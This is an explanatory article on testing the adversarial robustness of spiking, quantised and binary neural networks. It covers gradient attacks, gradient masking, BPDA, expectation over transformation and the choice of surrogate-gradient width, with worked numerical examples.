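# Testing the adversarial robustness of non-differentiable neural networks

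## What does a robustness claim say, and which networks have no usable derivative?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "lorry". A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple "activation function" before sending the results to the next layer.

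Researchers usually test a network's robustness by attacking it. The standard attacks compute the derivative of the network's error with respect to each pixel, then change every pixel in the direction that increases the error. This works well when every layer has a useful derivative, but some networks have layers without one. Spiking networks imitate the all-or-nothing pulses of biological neurons. Quantised networks round their internal numbers to a few levels, and binary networks round them to two. Engineers build such networks to save energy and memory, but the pulses and the rounding are step functions, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. If an attack on such a network fails, the network may be robust, or the attack may only have lacked a usable derivative.

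### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, including networks trained on different data.

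"Slightly" needs a number, and the number belongs to the threat model: the stated limits on the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. As for knowledge, a white-box attacker has full access to the network, while a black-box attacker can only query it or work on a substitute. The capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the change to the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put the definition formally. Take an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as class $c$, and let $g_k(z)$ be the network's score for class $k$ on an input $z$. Then $z$ is adversarial if

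$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x, z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and $d$ measures distance. The most common choice for $d$ is the ℓ∞ (L-infinity) norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. A claim of high accuracy at that budget would prove that the test was flawed.

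Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not keep to such a budget, but they argue that a network which fails under small per-pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. They also ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the network works, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

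### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Evaluators summarise most tests with two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the network misclassifies, usually calculated only over inputs that it classified correctly before the attack.

Suppose a made-up network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 80%. An attack then breaks 75% of those 800 images, which is 600. That leaves 200 correct answers out of 1,000, so the robust accuracy is 20%. In general,

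$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

The success rate depends on which images are counted. Counting every wrong answer among all 1,000 images would give 80% for the same attack, because that includes the 200 images the network misclassified before the attack. The success rate alone isn't enough to rank networks by robustness. A second network with 50% clean accuracy and a 60% attack success rate also has 20% robust accuracy, even though the attack succeeded less often against it.

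### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed it the altered version and check. If an attack fails, a better search might still find an altered image within the budget that fools the network. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, provided that every altered image counted as a success stays within the budget and is misclassified by the real network, not a stand-in.

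Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the same point in terms of loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The true adversarial risk uses the worst input in the neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$ of each image, while a test uses whichever input the attack $f$ happens to return:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(x', y)\Big], \qquad \hat{R}_f = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] \le R.$$

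Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Uesato and colleagues call the gap $R - \hat{R}_f$ the network's "obscurity" to that attack. Testing on more images will not close the gap, because the error comes from the attack's search rather than from the sample size. This error always makes the network look more robust than it is.

A defence's accuracy under attack can be far lower than first reported. One defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept about 75% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 in its original test, but Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10%. They also reduced another defence's accuracy on the much larger ImageNet collection from 75% to zero at 2/255. Two years later, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with a standard set of attacks. In all but one case, they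 found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

### Three gradient attacks

Random noise is a poor way to search for failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Attackers therefore use the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the network's loss with respect to each pixel value.

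Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε.

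They argue that this works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If a unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the weighted sum by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and an average weight size of 0.1, the sum shifts by about 9.6, although each value changes by only about 0.03. FGSM takes one step and was designed to need little computation. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

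Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects course each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big).$$

Here $k$ is the step number, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range. The search often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand any attack that uses only gradients. But their networks had usable gradients. On a network of step functions, PGD has to follow a substitute for the derivative, so tightly clustered losses are no longer evidence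 that it has found the worst case.

PGD also depends on a good choice of step size. Croce and Hein removed that choice in Auto-PGD (APGD), which adds momentum and adjusts the step as it goes. For a per-pixel budget,

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta_k \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big),$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \mu\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + (1-\mu)(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

The point $z_{k+1}$ is where plain PGD would go. The weight $\mu$, fixed at 0.75, mixes that move with the previous one. The step size $\eta_k$ starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps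 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches broadly before it refines its result.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD outperformed the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 models. The exceptions were mainly models with gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist but an attacker has no useful gradient for finding them.

The same machinery serves for defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, solves a min-max problem:

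$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most harmful change $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

### Spiking neurons

Time is the main thing that separates a spiking network from an ordinary one. The network looks at an image for $T$ time steps, and at each step every neuron sends either a spike (1) or nothing (0). The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In discrete time, following Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, it obeys three equations:

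$$u(t) = \lambda\, v(t-1) + \sum_i w_i\, s_i(t)$$

$$s(t) = H\big(u(t) - V_{th}\big)$$

$$v(t) = u(t)\,\big(1 - s(t)\big)$$

The first line updates the neuron's membrane potential. It keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the old potential $v(t-1)$ and adds the incoming spikes $s_i(t)$, each multiplied by its weight $w_i$. The second line compares the new potential $u(t)$ with the threshold $V_{th}$. $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so the neuron fires when the potential reaches the threshold. The third line resets the potential to zero after a spike. A "soft" reset subtracts $V_{th}$ instead. If $\lambda = 1$, the potential doesn't leak, and the model becomes the plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

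With a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9 and a constant input of 0.4 per step, the neuron's potential climbs to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, so the neuron fires at the third step and starts again. Any constant input between 0.37 and 0.52 gives exactly the same spikes, and somewhere above 0.52 the pattern jumps to one spike every two steps. The output depends on the input, but its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

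Images can be fed into a spiking network by Poisson coding or direct coding. Under Poisson coding, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel at each time step and emits a spike if the pixel value is larger. A value of 0.7 gives about seven spikes in ten steps, but the exact spike train differs from run to run, so the network's answer may differ too. Direct coding feeds the pixel value into the first layer as a constant current at every step. It involves no randomness and needs far fewer steps. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) uses direct coding throughout and cites a reduction in delay by a factor of 5 to 100. At the output, Özdenizci and Legenstein let the last layer accumulate potential without firing and convert the totals after $T$ steps into class probabilities.

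Spiking networks are attractive because they can use less energy. Since a spike is 0 or 1, a neuron can add the weights of the inputs that fired, without multiplying, and it computes nothing when no spikes arrive. Xu and colleagues quote earlier measurements of 0.66 millijoules per image for a spiking network against 111 for a conventional one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 102 against 1,035 on CIFAR-10. Such ratios depend heavily on what is counted. *Activation-Flexible ANN-to-SNN Conversion with Finite-State Markov Neurons* (2026) cautions that counting only spike-triggered additions leaves out memory access, communication and random-number generation.

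### Quantised and binary networks

Quantisation keeps the ordinary layout, without time steps, and coarsens the numbers. Rounding to a grid of spacing $\Delta$ replaces a value $a$ by

$$q(a) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}(a / \Delta).$$

Rounding to the nearest multiple of $\Delta = 0.25$ turns both 0.60 and 0.62 into 0.5, but 0.63 into 0.75. Weights stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 32 take a quarter of the memory, and whole-number arithmetic uses less energy than floating-point arithmetic. A binary network uses only one bit. Its activation function is the sign function, which outputs +1 for inputs of zero or more and −1 otherwise, and its weights are usually +1 or −1 as well. One-bit weights take 1/32 of the memory of 32-bit weights, and multiplying two values only requires checking whether their signs agree.

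Whether a network has a usable gradient with respect to the image depends on which parts are rounded. Weights are fixed during an attack, so a network with rounded weights and ordinary activations still has an ordinary gradient. Rounded activations lie on the path from image to loss, so they make that gradient zero or undefined. Both kinds of rounding complicate training, which needs derivatives with respect to the weights.

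### How anyone trains such networks

Backpropagation, the standard training method, computes the gradient from the output backwards. At each unit it multiplies the error arriving from the layer above by the slope of the unit's activation function:

$$\delta_i = \sigma'(a_i) \sum_k W_{ki}\, \delta_k .$$

Here $a_i$ is the weighted input to unit $i$, $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$, $\delta_k$ is the error of unit $k$ in the next layer, and $W_{ki}$ is the weight connecting unit $i$ to unit $k$. If $\sigma$ is a step function, its slope is zero, so the product is zero and no error signal reaches the earlier layers.

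Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the common remedy, which owes something to earlier work on binary networks. The forward pass keeps the true step. In the backward pass a made-up smooth function, the surrogate gradient, takes the place of $\sigma'$. A popular one, based on the arctangent, appears in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*:

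$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}.$$

The variable $x$ is the distance of the potential from the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness of the bump. A large $\alpha$ makes it tall and narrow. The usual surrogate for rounding is the straight-through estimator, which is cruder because it treats the rounding function as if it returned its input unchanged.

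Spiking networks also need backpropagation through time, because a neuron's potential depends on its own past. This method unrolls the network into $T$ copies, one per time step, that share the same weights, and sends the errors back through both the layers and the time steps. The computer must store every neuron's state at every step, so memory use grows with $T$.

An approximate derivative is good enough for training, where following roughly the right direction over many images produces an accurate network. An attack needs a better approximation because it must find the right direction for one particular image. By default, an attacker on a spiking network reuses the surrogate derivative from training. Attacks that run the real network forwards and a differentiable substitute backwards are called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) attacks.

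Engineers can also avoid spike-based training by training an ordinary network with ReLU activations (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), copying its weights, and replacing each ReLU with an integrate-and-fire neuron. They then set each threshold near the largest activation that the original layer or channel produced, as *Temporal Misalignment in ANN-SNN Conversion and Its Mitigation via Probabilistic Spiking Neurons* (2025) describes.

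Conversion works because firing rates can stand in for activations. With no leak, a threshold of 1, a soft reset and a constant bias $b$, each step adds the input and subtracts any spike. Averaging over $T$ steps, as *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) does, gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s(t) = \sum_i w_i \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_i(t)\right) + b + \frac{v(0) - v(T)}{T}.$$

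The left side is the neuron's firing rate, and the right side is the ordinary weighted sum plus an error term. If the potential stays between zero and the threshold, the error is smaller than $1/T$. A neuron with a negative total input does not fire, just as a ReLU outputs zero. A smaller error bound requires more time steps. Four steps allow an error of up to a quarter of the threshold, which is why early converted networks ran for thousands of steps. Many later methods reduce the number of steps by fine-tuning the converted network with surrogate gradients.

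### The early claim of inherent robustness

Spiking networks may have attracted interest beyond hardware engineering because they also seemed hard to fool. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two spiking networks of the same layout, one converted from an ordinary network and one trained directly on spikes. The spiking networks lost less accuracy than the ordinary one under black-box attacks but more under most white-box attacks. White-box FGSM at 8/255 reduced accuracy by 27.8 percentage points for the ordinary network, 43.5 for the converted network and 35.5 for the network trained on spikes.

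A year later the claim was stronger. In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) tested three network layouts with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for networks that were converted and then trained further with surrogate gradients.

| Layout and data | Attack | Ordinary | Converted spiking | Further-trained spiking |
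|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | white-box | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | black-box | 9.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | white-box | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | black-box | 41.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | white-box | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | black-box | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

The 2020 paper attributes the robustness of the further-trained networks to two features. The first is that Poisson coding is coarse over few time steps. Cutting the steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under black-box FGSM attack by about 5 points. The second is the leak, which makes neurons fire less. Increasing it raised accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 points.

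These advantages are modest. In the white-box rows, the attacks nearly defeat every network, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the networks' ranking reverses. The black-box images all came from a separately trained ordinary network, so a spiking network may have done better on them simply because it resembled the source less. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) later found that ordinary training did too little to bring out any inherent robustness in spiking networks with direct coding and few time steps.

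The two Sharmin papers also disagree on whether attack images made from spiking networks are stronger than those made from ordinary ones. The 2019 paper found them stronger, while the 2020 paper found them weaker. In the 2020 tests, PGD images from an ordinary network left a second ordinary network with 4.7% accuracy, while images from a further-trained spiking network left it with 13.8%. The two studies used different layouts, and they also computed the gradient differently. The earlier one copied the spiking network's weights into an ordinary network and differentiated that, and the later one used surrogate gradients through time. If the choice of stand-in derivative can change an attack's strength that much, a robustness figure for a spiking network partly reflects that choice. Using an attack built for spiking neurons, Wang and colleagues conclude that the field has significantly overestimated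 the robustness of current spiking networks.

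## Why do gradient attacks fail on step functions, and what replaces the missing derivative?

Rounding alone is enough to stop a gradient attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows this with a construction that works for any image classifier. Take an undefended network $g$ and put a staircase function $h$ in front of it, which rounds each pixel value up to one of $c$ levels:

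$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil c x \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$, the staircase only reduces the pixels to 8-bit precision, which most image files already use. The combined network $f$ therefore gives almost the same answers as $g$ and is just as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of $f$ is zero almost everywhere. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the image unchanged, and PGD stays at its starting point. An evaluator who trusted these attacks would report a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

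CLEVER, which estimates robustness from the gradients at random points near an image, fails in the same way. On the staircase network those gradients are all zero, so the CLEVER score indicates high robustness. Goodfellow also replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a small fraction δ of the step. This makes the function continuous but doesn't help much, because a random point has a non-zero derivative only with probability δ. An attacker needs a derivative that describes how the loss changes over the whole budget, and neither version of the staircase has one.

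### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Such a model has no gradient to follow, yet images that fool a smoothed version of it often fool the original too. Goodfellow's wider definition also includes gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction. This definition suits networks of step functions better, because an attacker always has to supply a derivative for them, and that derivative may be misleading.

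The 2016 paper also demonstrated a way around masking. The attacker sends inputs to the target network, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and runs FGSM on the substitute to produce images that are then used against the target. For one network, adversarially trained with a budget of 0.15, FGSM at a budget of 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time with the network's own gradient (the white-box attack) and 39% of the time with the substitute's. The white-box attacker knows strictly more, so the white-box attack did worse only because the network's own gradient was a poor guide. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, both success rates were below 2%, so that network's resistance at that budget did not come from masking alone.

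Defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training images, also made networks look more robust than they were. FGSM failed when applied directly to distilled networks but succeeded when it used the gradients of a substitute network. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that this defence was the state of the art and that a stronger white-box attack defeated it within a year.

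Gradient masking can also be unintended, as it is in spiking and binary networks. A network that masks gradients may still be robust, but a plain gradient attack can't determine whether it is.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three kinds of masking that follow directly from a defence's design. They call such masking "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish it from masking that a network happens to learn in training.

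A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, either because an operation has no derivative or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. Spikes, rounding and the sign function all shatter gradients.

Stochastic gradients arise when the network or its input encoding is random at test time. Each run uses a new random draw, so the gradient from one run does not match the network used in the next.

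Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, especially when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes together, so the product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. For example, the slope of a standard sigmoid function never exceeds 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers multiply the gradient by at most $0.25^{10}$, about one millionth, ignoring the weights. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny but correct gradient still works unless the computer rounds it to zero. Goodfellow points out that saturated sigmoid units can cause this rounding.

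A deep spiking network with Poisson coding can have all of these problems at once, because its neurons are step functions, its input is random, and backpropagation through time unrolls it into a long chain.

### The 2018 case study

Nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, argued for white-box robustness without proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine methods, each under the threat model in its own paper. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

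| Method | What it does | Type of obfuscation | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 0.031 | 5% |
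| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales and shifts the image at random | Stochastic | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | None | 0.031 | 47% |
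| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on images made from an earlier network | None | 0.015 | 15% |

The rows are hard to compare because the papers used different datasets. For instance, Defense-GAN's 55% is on handwritten digits, while random resizing was tested on the much harder ImageNet. Three of the papers also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the method alone. The two approaches without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either.

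The case study is relevant to spiking and binary networks, although none of the nine was one, because it tested the techniques attackers now use to get past a step function.

### The straight-through estimator

An attacker could try to estimate the missing derivative by changing one pixel value slightly, running the network again and measuring how the loss changes. Repeating this for every value in a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 3,000 runs per attack step. A small change also usually leaves every step function's output unchanged, so most of the measurements would be zero.

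The straight-through estimator treats a step as the identity function in the backward pass, which takes almost no extra computation. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They describe the estimator as clearly biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but they don't guarantee this for several layers. In their test on handwritten digits, however, the network trained with it had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven versions compared.

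Athalye and colleagues turned the estimator into an attack. Many defences consist of an ordinary classifier $f$ behind a preprocessing function $g$ that changes the image only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The derivative of $g$ is then roughly that of the identity, and

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_{x'} f(x')\big|_{x' = g(x)}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the preprocessor, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the processed image, and applies that gradient to the original image. This defeats Goodfellow's staircase function, which changes no pixel value by more than 1/255. It also defeated the 2018 defences that compress the image as a JPEG or reduce each pixel to fewer bits.

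The straight-through estimator is much less accurate inside a binary network. It treats the sign function as the identity, but the sign function turns an input of 40 into 1. The estimator also gives that neuron the same slope as a neuron with an input of 0.01, although only the second is close to changing its output.

### BPDA step by step

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general method, and the straight-through estimator is a special case of it. The attacker first chooses a differentiable function $g$ that resembles the step function. One step of the attack then goes as follows:

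1. Run the current image through the real network, with every step function in place, and store the value that enters each layer.
2. Compute the loss from the real network's output.
3. Work backwards through the layers with the chain rule. At an ordinary layer, use its true derivative. At a step function, use the derivative of $g$. Evaluate both at the stored values.
4. Move the image along the resulting gradient, clip it to the budget, and check on the real network whether the label has changed.

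For a chain of three layers with one number passing between them, and a step function in the middle layer $f_2$, the calculation is

$$\frac{dL}{dx} \approx L'(a_3)\; f_3'(a_2)\; g'(a_1)\; f_1'(x),$$

$$a_1 = f_1(x), \qquad a_2 = f_2(a_1), \qquad a_3 = f_3(a_2).$$

The attack uses only the slope of the stand-in $g$. It computes $a_2$ with the real step function, so the layers above receive the same numbers as in normal use.

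Replacing the step function with a smooth one in the forward pass introduces small errors that add up. Suppose ten spiking neurons are all just below their thresholds. In the real network each outputs 0, so a neuron in the next layer that adds their outputs receives 0. A smooth function might output 0.4 for each of them, and the next neuron would receive 4. If its threshold is 3, it fires in the smoothed network but not in the real one. Every derivative further up would then describe a state that the real network isn't in, and an image that fools the smoothed network may not fool the real one.

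Athalye and colleagues tested replacing the layer with its approximation in both passes. This was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more iterations, however, because each step is slightly wrong. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

BPDA works well against thermometer encoding, which is a form of quantisation. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. The paper that proposed the defence included an attack designed for this discrete code, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 1% at half that budget and to zero at the full budget.

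The encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the attack used in its original evaluation. Adversarial images made on a different network reduced this to 67%, which suggested that the white-box attack was underperforming, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. The combination did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50%, because the network had trained against an attack that couldn't find its real weaknesses.

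For an ordinary network, BPDA takes little programming. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a toolbox with a BPDA wrapper. The user passes in the defence and a second function whose derivative replaces the defence's own. Spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients already have a replacement derivative, so an attack that reuses it is BPDA applied to every neuron at every time step.

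### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image before classifying it, the attacker optimises the average result over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Ten random draws per step were enough for EOT to reduce stochastic activation pruning to zero accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The defence had previously been tested only with a single gradient step. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" had tested its resizing defence against attacks on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a wider attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted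 as successful only if the image fooled the network in all ten trials.

EOT is not enough for Poisson coding. For any fixed random draw, the encoder is a step function of the pixel value, so its derivative is zero, and so is the average over many draws. The equation above swaps the derivative and the average, which is only valid if each draw is differentiable. The straight-through estimator replaces the zero derivative with one. This suits Poisson coding because the average spike equals the pixel value, so the slope of the average is exactly one. An attacker can draw several spike trains, run the real network on each, use surrogate gradients at the neurons and the identity at the encoder, and average the resulting gradients.

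### Going around a long computation

Athalye and colleagues suggest handling vanishing and exploding gradients by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable. Suppose a defence runs a long optimisation loop $g$ on the image and then classifies the result with $f$. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attack then searches over $z$ and only has to differentiate $f(h(z))$, which does not include the loop.

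Defense-GAN uses a generator that turns a random vector into a picture of a digit. The defence searches for the generated picture closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's vectors directly and always found a generated picture that fooled the classifier. On average, the change from the original image was less than 1.5 times the change needed to fool the undefended network.

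A defence that found the closest generated picture exactly would have left these images unchanged and misclassified them. The actual search is imprecise and altered them, so this attack failed on the working system. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, the partial break listed in the table. BPDA also cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%, although the PixelDefend paper had ruled out an end-to-end attack because of vanishing gradients and the computation required.

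Reparameterisation has no obvious counterpart for spiking networks, because the long chain of computation is the classifier itself and no choice of image avoids it. Whether the gradient vanishes before it reaches the pixels depends on the surrogate slopes that multiply it.

### Too narrow and too wide: an example with two neurons

BPDA lets the attacker choose the substitute for the missing derivative. If the substitute is a surrogate gradient, much of that choice is about its width. A hypothetical network with one input and two spiking neurons illustrates how that choice can go wrong.

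An attacker wants to raise the loss. The input is 0.3 and the budget is 0.25, so the attacker can reach any value from 0.05 to 0.55. Neuron A fires when the input reaches 0.5, and it adds 1 to the loss. Neuron B fires at 3.3 and subtracts 5. The attacker should increase the input enough to make A fire, and can ignore B because its threshold is far outside the reachable range.

The attacker uses a triangular surrogate of width $w$,

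$$s(u) = \frac{\max(0,\; w - |u|)}{w^2},$$

where $u$ is the distance from the input to the threshold. The triangle always has an area of one, so a wider one is also lower. A is 0.2 from its threshold and B is 3.0 from its own, so the estimated gradient of the loss is $s(0.2) - 5\,s(3.0)$.

| Width $w$ | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The attack stalls |
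| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | The input rises to 0.55, A fires and the attack succeeds |
| 4 | 0.2375 | −0.3125 | −0.075 | The input falls to 0.05 and nothing fires |

At a width of 0.1, both neurons lie outside the triangle, so the gradient is zero, as it is with the true derivative. At a width of 4, the triangle also covers B. B's slope is small, but its weight of 5 makes its contribution larger than A's, so the attack moves in the wrong direction. In both cases the evaluator would record a failed attack on a network that is easy to fool. The attack works for any width between 0.2 and 3.7. The straight-through estimator also sends the attack the wrong way, because it gives each neuron a slope of 1, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4.

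Extra restarts help when the surrogate is too narrow, but not when it is too wide. If PGD starts from a random point within the budget, a surrogate of width 0.1 gives a nonzero gradient from A's threshold at any point above 0.4. Those points make up 30% of the range, so ten restarts succeed about 97% of the time. With thousands of pixels and neurons, a random start is much less likely to land close enough to the thresholds that matter. At a width of 4, the estimated gradient is negative at every point the attacker can reach, so the search always moves down and can succeed only if a random start lands above 0.5.

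The useful width depends on how far the budget can move a neuron's potential. In this example that distance is 0.25 for both neurons. In a real network it differs between layers, neurons and images, so one fixed width can be too narrow for some neurons and too wide for others.

### Why a good surrogate for training can fail in an attack

The wrong turn at width 4 also occurs outside the example built to produce it. In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Gygax and Zenke (2024) found the same effect in a small network that has a true gradient to compare against. They replaced the steps with sigmoids of steepness 100 and used a flatter surrogate of steepness 25.

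In their network, one unit feeds two others through weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and those two push the output in opposite directions. When the first unit outputs 0.5, the sign of the derivative depends on the difference between two products of weight and slope:

$$\text{true:}\quad 0.05 \times 0.0701 - 0.1 \times 0.0066 = +0.0028$$

$$\text{surrogate:}\quad 0.05 \times 0.227 - 0.1 \times 0.173 = -0.0060$$

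The second unit is far into the flat part of its true sigmoid, so a small change barely affects it. The wider surrogate gives it a substantial slope, which flips the sign of the derivative. The example uses the derivative with respect to a weight, but the error passes through the same two products on its way back to an input.

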